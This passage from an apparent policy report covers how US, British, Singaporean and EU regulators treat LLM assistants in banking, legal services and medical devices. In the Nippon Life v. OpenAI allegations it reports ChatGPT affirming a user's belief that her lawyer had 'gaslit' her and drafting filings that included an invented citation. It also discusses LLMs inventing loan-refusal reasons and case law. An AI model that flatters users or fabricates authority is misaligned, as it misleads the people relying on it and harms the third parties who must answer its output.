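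On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that tells its examiners what to look for. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The term includes ordinary customer service chatbots, so the title is misleading for readers who associate it with machines far cleverer than people.

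The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have good reason to prepare for the topics it lists for examiners. In its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says only that the framework shows what examiners may consider.

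Several of the topics concern the period before launch. A bank may document what the system is designed to do and not to do, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank may assess the risk of each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may also give someone the authority to approve the system at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which serve as launch gates. The OCC describes all of these steps as options.

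Under the framework, risk can depend more on the consequences of a failure and on how much the system can do without a person than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A bank that starts letting its assistant move money should therefore reassess it, even if the LLM has not changed.

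The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. A bank can't have someone approve every answer about opening hours, so most of a customer assistant's work will have a human on the loop at best. That control depends on the person's practical ability to intervene, which is limited when one employee is watching 300 chats at once.

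State examiners are also preparing to inspect AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. Many of those banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so a community bank that considers SR 26-2 irrelevant could still face detailed questions about its chatbot.

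*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking the largest banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The regulators worry mainly about cyberattacks and rogue agents, rather than chatbot errors such as quoting the wrong fee. A customer assistant with access to accounts could also give attackers a way into the bank, so its security belongs in the launch review.

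### Laws that apply to any technology

Model risk guidance is legally the weakest part of the US framework. Credit and consumer laws bind a lender whether it uses a clerk, a formula or an LLM.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But an LLM asked to explain a refusal can easily produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A customer might hear that her income was too low when the actual reason was a missed payment, and spend a year trying to earn more instead of correcting her credit record. The safest design is for the assistant to retrieve the reasons the lender recorded at the time and add none of its own.

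The same statute prohibits discrimination in lending. In 2025, the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general over its underwriting model. CIMCON, a software vendor that uses the case to argue for better AI governance, says the model used default rates at the applicant's college, which acted as a proxy for race. The case was about a scoring model, but a chatbot can also discriminate, for example by encouraging one customer to apply and steering another towards a cheaper product because of how each writes.

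The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to stop applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to practices that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, so lenders should check the current federal rule. State law can still cover such practices, as it does in Massachusetts.

Federal law also prohibits deceptive practices in consumer finance, even unintentional ones. If the assistant tells customers that a transfer is free when it costs $25, the bank can't defend itself by blaming the LLM. A disclaimer that the assistant may be wrong is unlikely to help much when the customer has no easier way to find the correct fee.

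Investment products involve two more regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, requires them to supervise their business and keep their public communications fair and balanced. Neither regulator exempts recommendations written by software.

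FINRA has been more specific than the banking agencies about generative AI. *AI in the Crosshairs*, a note by the law firm Taft, quotes FINRA's suggestion that firms consider testing for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. FINRA also suggests monitoring prompts and responses after launch to confirm that the system still works as expected and complies with the rules. These are suggestions, but a firm that did neither would struggle to show that it was supervising the tool.

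A customer who asks a bank's assistant what interest her savings earn may then ask whether she would do better in a fund. If the assistant names one, it may have made an investment recommendation, although the bank approved the assistant only for questions about accounts. Before launch, the bank needs to decide where such conversations should stop and test that they stop there.

A bank keeps these duties when it buys the assistant from a supplier. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, summarises the April guidance as meaning that a bank still carries the model risk when it outsources a model. That part of SR 26-2 doesn't formally apply to an LLM either, but separate guidance that the agencies issued in 2023 covers a bank's relationships with all kinds of suppliers, and the credit and consumer laws apply to the bank in any case. The bank should find out whether the supplier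 will give notice of model changes, allow testing and report incidents before it signs a contract, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

### Britain: existing duties and supervised testing

The FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers, applies its existing rules to AI, as British regulators have not written a separate rulebook for it. The most important rule for an assistant is the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must also test important communications where appropriate, to check that customers can understand them. An accurate answer about mortgage penalties could therefore breach the rules if customers can't understand it.

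Britain's senior managers regime also makes a named executive responsible for each main area of a firm's business and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. Because that executive may have to defend the launch personally, they have a strong reason to ask for the test results.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, set out its own model risk principles in a 2023 statement called SS1/23. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, in practice mainly the larger ones. The principles cover mostly the same topics as the American guidance: identifying and classifying models, governance, development, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage when a model falls short. But the PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs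 and does not exclude generative AI, so a large bank may have to treat an assistant as a model in the UK even if it does not have to in the US.

A firm that is unsure how the rules apply can ask to join the FCA's AI Live Testing. This is more useful than a general statement of principles, because the firm can ask about its own product. However, places are limited, taking part does not count as approval, and the firm remains responsible for any harm to customers.

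In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened while consumers were exposed to possible harm, and called for clearer guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice partly meet that request. They help a firm recognise a bad process but set no threshold for an acceptable one.

According to Anand and colleagues, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. For an assistant, a recovery plan could be as simple as a switch that sends every customer to the call centre. The bank should test the switch on a busy day before launch, since the call centre may have fewer staff by the time the bank needs it.

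### Singapore: guidelines written for AI

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, a step the American agencies put off. The guidelines cover every form of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's record of the policy's progress, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

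The guidelines take effect in two stages. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The parts on AI life cycle controls, and on the skills and resources a firm needs, apply from 7 October 2028. The life cycle controls include testing before launch, so the expectations that matter most for a launch decision apply only from the later date.

MAS developed the final guidelines from a draft it published in November 2025, which covered the same four areas. Under the draft, a firm would identify where it used AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. The life cycle controls included evaluation and testing, human oversight, fairness, supplier risk, a review before deployment, and monitoring and change control afterwards. An American model validator would find all of this familiar, except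 that MAS explicitly applied it to generative AI and to AI bought from suppliers.

MAS intended firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to their size and risk, so a small fund manager that uses an LLM to summarise news would not need the controls of a large bank. The industry broadly welcomed the idea. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI use while protecting consumers and financial stability. Trade associations have reason to be polite to regulators, but the support is plausibly sincere because large firms already do much of this work for their other models.

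Firms can use published guidance to work out the details. In March 2026 MAS released a toolkit that includes a handbook and case studies. Twenty-four banks, insurers and other organisations helped develop it. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* reports that a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking the same month. A small American bank, which has to rely on its own governance, could use much of the material in both.

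### Insurers

US insurers are regulated mainly by the states. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states had adopted it by 2025. Regulators in those states expect insurers to have a written programme for their use of AI, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the AI systems they buy, and can ask for the records during an investigation. The MAS guidelines apply to insurers in Singapore, and the Consumer Duty to those selling to retail customers in Britain. For an insurer, a chatbot that explains a policy is usually less risky than a tool that decides claims, but a wrong answer about cover can leave a family without a payment they were counting on.

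### One assistant in three countries

Suppose a large bank plans to launch its customer assistant in New York, London and Singapore in March 2027. The assistant can answer questions but can't move money. The bank expects 100,000 conversations a month in each city, including 1,000 from customers who want to know why it refused them a loan.

In New York, the bank itself decides whether to launch. It should still write down the assistant's purpose and limits, test it and name an owner, because an OCC examiner may ask about all three. The bank should pay particular attention to conversations with refused borrowers. If the assistant invents a reason for the refusal in 2% of these conversations, 20 people a month will get a false explanation. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall accuracy will still be 99.98%, so a report to the board that gives only that figure would hide the problem. Errors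 like these show why the OCC framework suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

The bank could reduce the problem by making the assistant quote the recorded reasons word for word. It could also send those 1,000 customers to a member of staff. At 15 minutes a call, that would take 250 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. This is a modest cost for a large bank and may be worth paying until the tests show the assistant can be trusted to answer the question.

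In London, the bank would probably have to include the assistant in its model inventory and validate it under the PRA's principles. A senior manager would be answerable for the launch. The Consumer Duty would also require the bank to consider customers who may struggle with a chatbot, such as someone closing the account of a parent who has just died. If she gets correct answers but has to explain the death four times, she has not had a good outcome. The bank could apply to test the assistant with the FCA's support, but it would need to allow time for this before March.

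In Singapore, the oversight requirements in the new guidelines would take effect seven months after launch, and the life cycle controls a year after that, when the assistant would probably still be in use. The bank should therefore keep records of its testing and approval from the start. By October 2028 the supplier may have replaced the foundation model several times, and nobody will be able to test the version that the bank launched.

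## Legal services: licences, professional duties and invented citations

Legal regulators mostly license people and firms, not software, so the first question about a legal product is who, if anyone, is practising law when a client uses it. If a solicitor drafts a claim with an LLM tool and signs it, the solicitor is practising law. If a client uses the tool alone, its maker may need a licence, and in parts of the United States the maker may be breaking the law by offering the service at all. The EU has separate rules for AI that courts use.

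### What needs a licence in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales reserves six activities for licensed people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. Anyone may do most other legal work, such as giving advice for a fee. *Litigating in today's world* (Nelson, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who called the six activities "historical anachronisms" that are not based on any modern assessment of risk.

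The maker of the claims tool could therefore let it explain the plumber's rights and help him write his own letter without holding a licence, but would need one to conduct the case for him. Many companies offer only services that don't require a licence. In November 2026 the British government named four companies that use AI to improve access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). The AI assistant from Contend, one of the three, explains people's legal options and helps them prepare documents. General consumer law protects its users, but they don't have the compulsory insurance that comes with a regulated law firm.

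According to Marsh, an insurance broker, the Court of Appeal held in the Mazur case that unauthorised people may carry out litigation tasks if a licensed firm properly delegates and supervises the work. The case was about human staff, but it leaves firms asking who is really responsible for a piece of litigation, and the SRA has to ask the same when software does the work.

### How Garfield.Law got its licence

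Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the user uploads the invoice and any contract, and the software checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether the debtor looks solvent. It then drafts a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50. If the debtor still refuses to pay, it can draft the court claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial.

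The SRA spent about eight months on Garfield's application before announcing its approval in May 2025. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young said the SRA examined the product and its risks as well as the people. Although the licence belongs to the firm, the process was closer to product approval than is usual for a legal regulator.

The SRA made named solicitors answerable for every output and set two limits, which the Law Gazette describes as conditions. The system must not propose case law, because LLMs are prone to inventing it, and it must not take any step the client has not approved. The SRA also sought reassurance about how Garfield would check its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Like every regulated law firm, Garfield must carry a minimum level of insurance.

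Client approval protects against errors of fact more than errors of law. A plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler and what he charged, so he can correct those facts in a draft, but he probably can't tell whether the claim form asks for the right rate of interest. The firm therefore has to check for errors of law itself. Young read every document during a staggered launch and planned to move to checking samples once he was confident in the results.

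A year later, a lawyer was still checking the LLM-drafted documents. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that the lawyer rarely had to change anything, and that a human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young may be right, but a firm would also see few corrections if its reviewer had stopped reading carefully. The firm could test this by inserting known mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the reviewer caught.

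Garfield's results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. Users have started more than 600 claims, and the firm has recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In its first trial, a freelance consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the whole case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it in court. These figures don't show how many users lost, gave up or sent a letter with a mistake in it.

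The product's purpose is also slightly unclear. Garfield said on its website that it would not advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, but the software does tell users whether they have a claim. Unlike a lawyer, a plumber who is owed £3,000 may not see the difference between "you are in time to sue" and "you will probably win", so the maker of a tool like this should check what users think it has told them.

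### LawFairy's fixed rules

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or citizenship. Its founder, Raj Panasar, who prefers not to call the software AI, wrote immigration law into it as fixed rules, so the same facts always give the same result. LawFairy does not let an LLM decide anything about the law.

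Like LawFairy, Garfield has a rules-based system in overall control, but it uses LLMs to draft documents. LawFairy uses generative AI only to support its interface, so the two firms supervise their work differently. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that Panasar and others, including immigration lawyers, tested LawFairy's system thousands of times, and that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision.

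The testing argument is much stronger for LawFairy than for an LLM, because a tester who confirms one path through the rules has confirmed it for everyone with the same facts. But a mistake in the rules also affects all of those people, and somebody has to update the rules whenever the law changes. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, is concerned that such a system could miss an exception or a matter of discretion that nobody wrote into the rules. He also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement.

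LawFairy keeps its own role small. It charges £149 for an assessment and refers people who need advice to other firms. The software flags cases for human review when they depend on judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, describes its first completed consumer case, in which a Swiss man's human adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right one, and a solicitor then found further problems and took the application to approval. The system covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes, but in November the firm was still testing the consumer service.

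The hospital group faced a similar choice between fixed rules and an LLM for its discharge assistant. Fixed rules work better for immigration law than for recovery from surgery, because officials have already written down most of the immigration criteria.

### What American lawyers must check

In the United States, a builder that sells to lawyers can rely on a professional to take responsibility for the work. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how those rules apply to generative AI. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty to courts, supervision and fees. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the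 engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, however much time the tool saves.

The opinion is advisory, since state courts and bars discipline lawyers. Several states have added their own guidance in 2026. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* states the common position that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. California may go further, because a State Bar committee proposed in May adding duties about AI to the conduct rules themselves, including a duty to verify every AI output (California Courts, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026).

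Other states have taken up narrower problems. An Oregon opinion on AI agents that handle enquiries from new clients requires the lawyer to supervise the company that supplies the agent, and does not treat the agent as the lawyer's assistant (NWSidebar, *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, 2026). Virginia has sought comment on a proposed opinion about whether lawyers must look for AI errors in an opponent's filings, and when they must report the opponent (Virginia State Bar, *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902*, 2026).

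National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) calls some of the guidance incomplete, imprecise or incorrect. Rules that make lawyers responsible for their own work also have a more practical weakness, because checking takes time. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the lawyer needs five hours and will be tempted to skip some on a busy day. A builder can help by showing the exact passage that is supposed to support each statement, so that a check takes one minute rather than ten.

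### When the chatbot gives the advice

Selling legal LLM products directly to the public is riskier in the United States than in England. American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, and many apply the ban to advice and drafting as well as court work. People may represent themselves but may not have an unlicensed friend represent them. It is unclear whether courts would treat a chatbot like an unlicensed person or like a book of legal forms, which can generally be sold without a law licence.

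Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, seeking $10.3 million. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that she could not. She uploaded his letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said that he had. She then dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. The filings included one invented citation.

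In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but is not a lawyer and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for a tool it trained. OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is helpful and that it lacks intent seem compatible, since a calculator is useful without intending anything, though Kalish thinks they are inconsistent. The harder problem for OpenAI is that the company could still have been providing a legal service even if its software lacks intent.

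The case was still pending in October. Nippon relied on an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising law. Kalish considers a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services the obvious fit, but Nippon did not use it. Even a clear win for OpenAI could therefore leave other companies open to claims under the 1917 statute.

The most worrying feature for builders is that Dela Torre's opponent, not Dela Torre herself, sued over ChatGPT, because it had to respond to the filings. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was design, not hallucination, because whether a system provides legal information or practises law depends on what it is built to do. On that view, the claims tool could cite every case correctly and still be practising law without a licence.

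New York legislators want to let users sue as well. Senate Bill S7263 would stop chatbots from giving "substantive" responses that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave them. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a disclaimer would not protect the company that owns or deploys the chatbot, but the bill exempts developers who only license the underlying technology. The maker of the claims tool would therefore be liable, but probably not the supplier of its foundation model. The bill reached its third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026, according to Dechert, but the New York State Senate lists it in the Rules Committee, so it is not law. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information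 ends and legal practice begins. This is a fair objection, although existing bans on unauthorised practice have the same defect.

### Utah, Arizona and the FTC

Utah is one of two states that have tried licensing new kinds of legal provider. Since 2020 its Supreme Court has run a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies may offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, including software with no lawyer involved. Companies report complaints, and the regulator looks for a few kinds of harm, such as a wrong legal result or a customer who failed to exercise a right because of bad advice. This comes closer to measuring safety than a licence based on qualifications, but complaints miss customers who never learn that the advice was wrong.

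Since 2021, Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms if the firm obtains a licence and appoints a compliance lawyer. An AI company can therefore own a firm there and sell legal services to the public, with licensed lawyers responsible for the legal work. Thomas found in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had yet authorised the kind of AI-enabled firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had approved in England and Wales.

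The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned its advertising, and the agency did not decide whether the company had practised law. DoNotPay had advertised, for example, a feature that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. Besides the payment and the limits on future claims, the order required DoNotPay to write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. A company that has a licence, or doesn't need one, would still have to be able to prove its advertising claims.

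### How often legal tools get their sources wrong

The best-known measurement, from 2024, is now old. Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, put just over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools whose makers had advertised them as largely free of invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, in 43%. Some questions were deliberately tricky, so the rates in ordinary work may have been lower.

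The definition is less dated than the numbers. A tool that searches a database of real cases will seldom invent one, but it can still cite a real case for a proposition that the judge rejected. Someone who checks only whether the case exists will miss this error.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published scores for three specialist tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 American legal research questions. All four tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%. The specialist tools were better than ChatGPT at citing good authority. The scores combine several qualities, so they are not hallucination rates. The test did not include the tools from the Stanford study, and current models are much stronger than those in either test.

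Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that launched in November 2026 with the SRA's approval, said its system had found 151 of 152 issues that testers had planted in a document. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, told Legal Futures (*AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026) that there was "no room" for hallucinations because the AI draws only on trusted sources. The test does not support that claim, because it measured how many real issues the system missed (about 0.7%), not how many false ones it added. Fitzgerald sensibly has a solicitor check everything.

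Counts of mistakes in court are even harder to turn into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, which held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. The SRA received 42 reports of possible misuse of AI between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Both counts leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by Americans representing themselves, but AI detectors can be wrong, and most AI-assisted filings may be accurate.

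Penalties for lawyers over false citations have become heavier since the first famous case, in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In the 2025 case of Ayinde, an English court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators. Large firms make these mistakes too. According to the legal directory Chambers, Pinsent Masons gave a court false references and then used AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong.

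### Whether banning case law removes the hazard

The SRA's ban stops Garfield from citing invented cases, a mistake that has embarrassed many lawyers. But invented cases are among the easier errors to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. A mistake about what a plumber and his customer agreed over the phone is harder to catch, because it can't be checked in a database.

The SRA's warning notice to solicitors, *Misuse of AI* (2026), defines hallucinations broadly enough to include "seemingly factual assertions". Statutes are also at risk. Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* notes that the lawyers in Ayinde misrepresented a statutory provision as well as citing false cases.

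Misreading a date can do the most damage, even if the LLM invents no cases. In England a creditor usually has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice. Suppose a plumber's invoice fell due in January 2021 and the LLM reads the year as 2022. A fixed rule that correctly adds six years will then give a deadline of January 2028 instead of January 2027. If the plumber waits until the summer of 2027, he will have lost the claim.

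Suppose the claims tool drafts 1,000 claims a month, of which 20 contain an invented case and another 30 contain a wrong date, name or amount. The ban would reduce the faulty claims from 50 to 30. That is worthwhile, but a reviewer is more likely to miss the errors in the remaining 30. The maker would do well to show the client each important fact next to the document it came from, and to measure factual and deadline errors separately from citation errors.

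The ban could also leave the plumber having to find a lawyer. If the customer's solicitor relies on a case in the defence, the plumber may need to answer with another, which the tool cannot propose. This drawback is probably minor in small debt claims, which depend mostly on facts, but it would be much more serious in employment or housing disputes.

### Lighter or stricter control

One argument for lighter control is that some people cannot afford a lawyer. Young got the idea for Garfield from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them cost too much. Young said the consultant who won £7,000 could not have afforded lawyers either. For such people, a tool that is somewhat worse than a solicitor may be far better than nothing. Many already use general chatbots, which were not designed for legal work, and strict rules for specialist tools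 could push more people towards them. Human advisers also make serious mistakes, as LawFairy's Swiss client discovered.

The consumer-protection reply is that bad legal advice harms the clients themselves. In a case described in CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the court ordered an applicant who had relied on false authorities to pay 75% of the other side's reasonable costs from a certain date. Opponents suffer too, because a tool that makes claims cheap to bring does so whether or not they have merit, and a customer who ignores a bad claim can lose by default. Young maintains that defendants benefit from Garfield because it presents claims properly. That is plausible for claims with a sound basis, but a well-presented demand for money they don't owe may frighten people into paying.

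The access argument is strongest for narrow tools that a licensed firm takes responsibility for. Daniel Lundqvist, another lawyer Thomas interviewed, said that the SRA allows AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law", and both of its early approvals fit that description. The argument is weaker for having no licence at all, because Garfield has shown that a regulated firm can charge £2 for a letter. An eight-month review is a burden for a start-up, and a regulator could reasonably shorten it for the next debt-recovery tool. It should be more reluctant to drop the insurance requirement, because if a mistake by the tool loses the plumber a valid £7,000 claim, he will need someone to sue who can afford to pay him.

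## When the law treats the product as high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act adds another set of launch requirements to the rules for medical devices, banking and legal services. The heaviest apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in certain regulated products or for purposes the Act lists. These systems are legal, but their providers must test them, document them and arrange for people to oversee them.

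An LLM that assesses mortgage applicants is high-risk, and the discharge assistant almost certainly is too, but a bank's assistant that answers questions about charges is not. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route to high-risk status under the EU AI Act covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be either the product or a safety component of it, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, policing and access to essential services. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exception for minor tasks applies.

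The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains both routes most fully and gives many worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Providers should recheck any close case when the final version appears.

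Whether a product is high-risk usually depends on its intended use, as under the FDA's device rules, and sales material counts as evidence of that use. A vendor that advertises an LLM for assessing borrowers can't avoid high-risk status by ruling out that use in its terms of service. Even a general assistant may count as high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and its documents don't consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses.

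A high-risk system stays in that class even if an employee approves every output, because the Act already requires human oversight of such systems. Splitting the work among several components also does little to avoid the classification. If a bank uses an LLM to extract income and debts from payslips and a second model to turn those figures into a credit score, the draft guidelines treat the combination as one high-risk system, even though the extraction might look like a minor task by itself.

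### How EU device law classifies the discharge assistant

EU law sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11, the main provision for software, puts software in Class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and most other software is in Class I.

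In the EU, as in Britain, outside assessment generally starts at Class IIa. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, does the assessment. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), confirms that Classes IIa, IIb and III therefore meet the conditions for high-risk AI and that ordinary Class I devices do not. A product that device law considers only moderately risky can thus be "high-risk" under the AI Act. The Act does not raise the product's device class, according to a summary by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff.

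The discharge assistant helps determine whether a patient gets urgent treatment, so it belongs in at least Class IIa. Because a missed blood clot can kill, a notified body could well argue for a higher class. The assistant would be high-risk AI in either case.

The hospital group might hope to use the EU provision for in-house devices, which lets a health institution make a device for its own patients without a notified body. Among other conditions, the institution must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and there must be no equivalent product on the market that meets its patients' needs. According to the MDCG, an in-house device does not become high-risk by the product route. But an assistant that sorts urgent patients from the rest could still be high-risk, because emergency triage is a listed use. The requirements would then apply eight months sooner, in December 2027.

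When the AI is only one part of a device, the question is whether it counts as a safety component. The July amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed that definition. Features that solely provide convenience or user assistance unrelated to safety no longer count, but features whose failure would endanger someone's health still do. For example, if an infusion pump has an LLM that explains its settings to nurses, and a wrong explanation could lead to an overdose, the LLM is a safety component even if the maker thinks of it as a manual.

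Regulated products were the hardest part of the negotiations. Mondaq reports that disagreement about them delayed a deal expected in April. The final text moved only machinery to the part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Medical devices stayed where they were, so their makers will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, which may let providers skip duplicate requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the deadline as 2028, but the date in the regulation is 2027. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate revision of device law, which could change the device classes and their connection to the AI Act. A device maker should check the proposal's progress before settling a compliance plan.

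### Listed uses in finance, health care and the courts

Annex III lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. The draft guidelines limit this to essential services, such as mortgages, ordinary loans and overdrafts, and exclude holiday loans and premium credit cards. Annex III itself does not contain that limit, so a lender takes a risk by relying on it before the guidelines are final.

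The draft is also unclear about sole traders, such as the plumber who used the claims tool. It counts them as individuals even in their business dealings, but one of its examples excludes a tool that scores a sole trader using only business data.

A bank's assistant can help a customer complete a loan application without becoming high-risk. According to the European Commission, it may even tell her how an answer could affect her chances of approval, as long as it plays no part in the formal assessment. This is generous to banks, because a customer who hears that her part-time job counts against her may never apply, even though nobody has assessed her.

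The listed insurance use is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals who want life or health cover. It does not include car insurance, home insurance or claims handling. An LLM that helps set a customer's health premium is therefore high-risk, but one that helps reject her claim for a hospital bill is not. The draft follows the Act's wording here, though many families would consider the rejected claim more serious.

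Annex III also covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A tool that rations home-care hours is one example. A tool that invites women to mammograms is high-risk if it also judges whether they are eligible. This category does not cover the discharge assistant, because its users are already patients and it does not decide who qualifies for care.

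Emergency triage more plausibly describes what the assistant does. This listed use includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances or triage emergency patients. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Software that only books appointments is not on the list.

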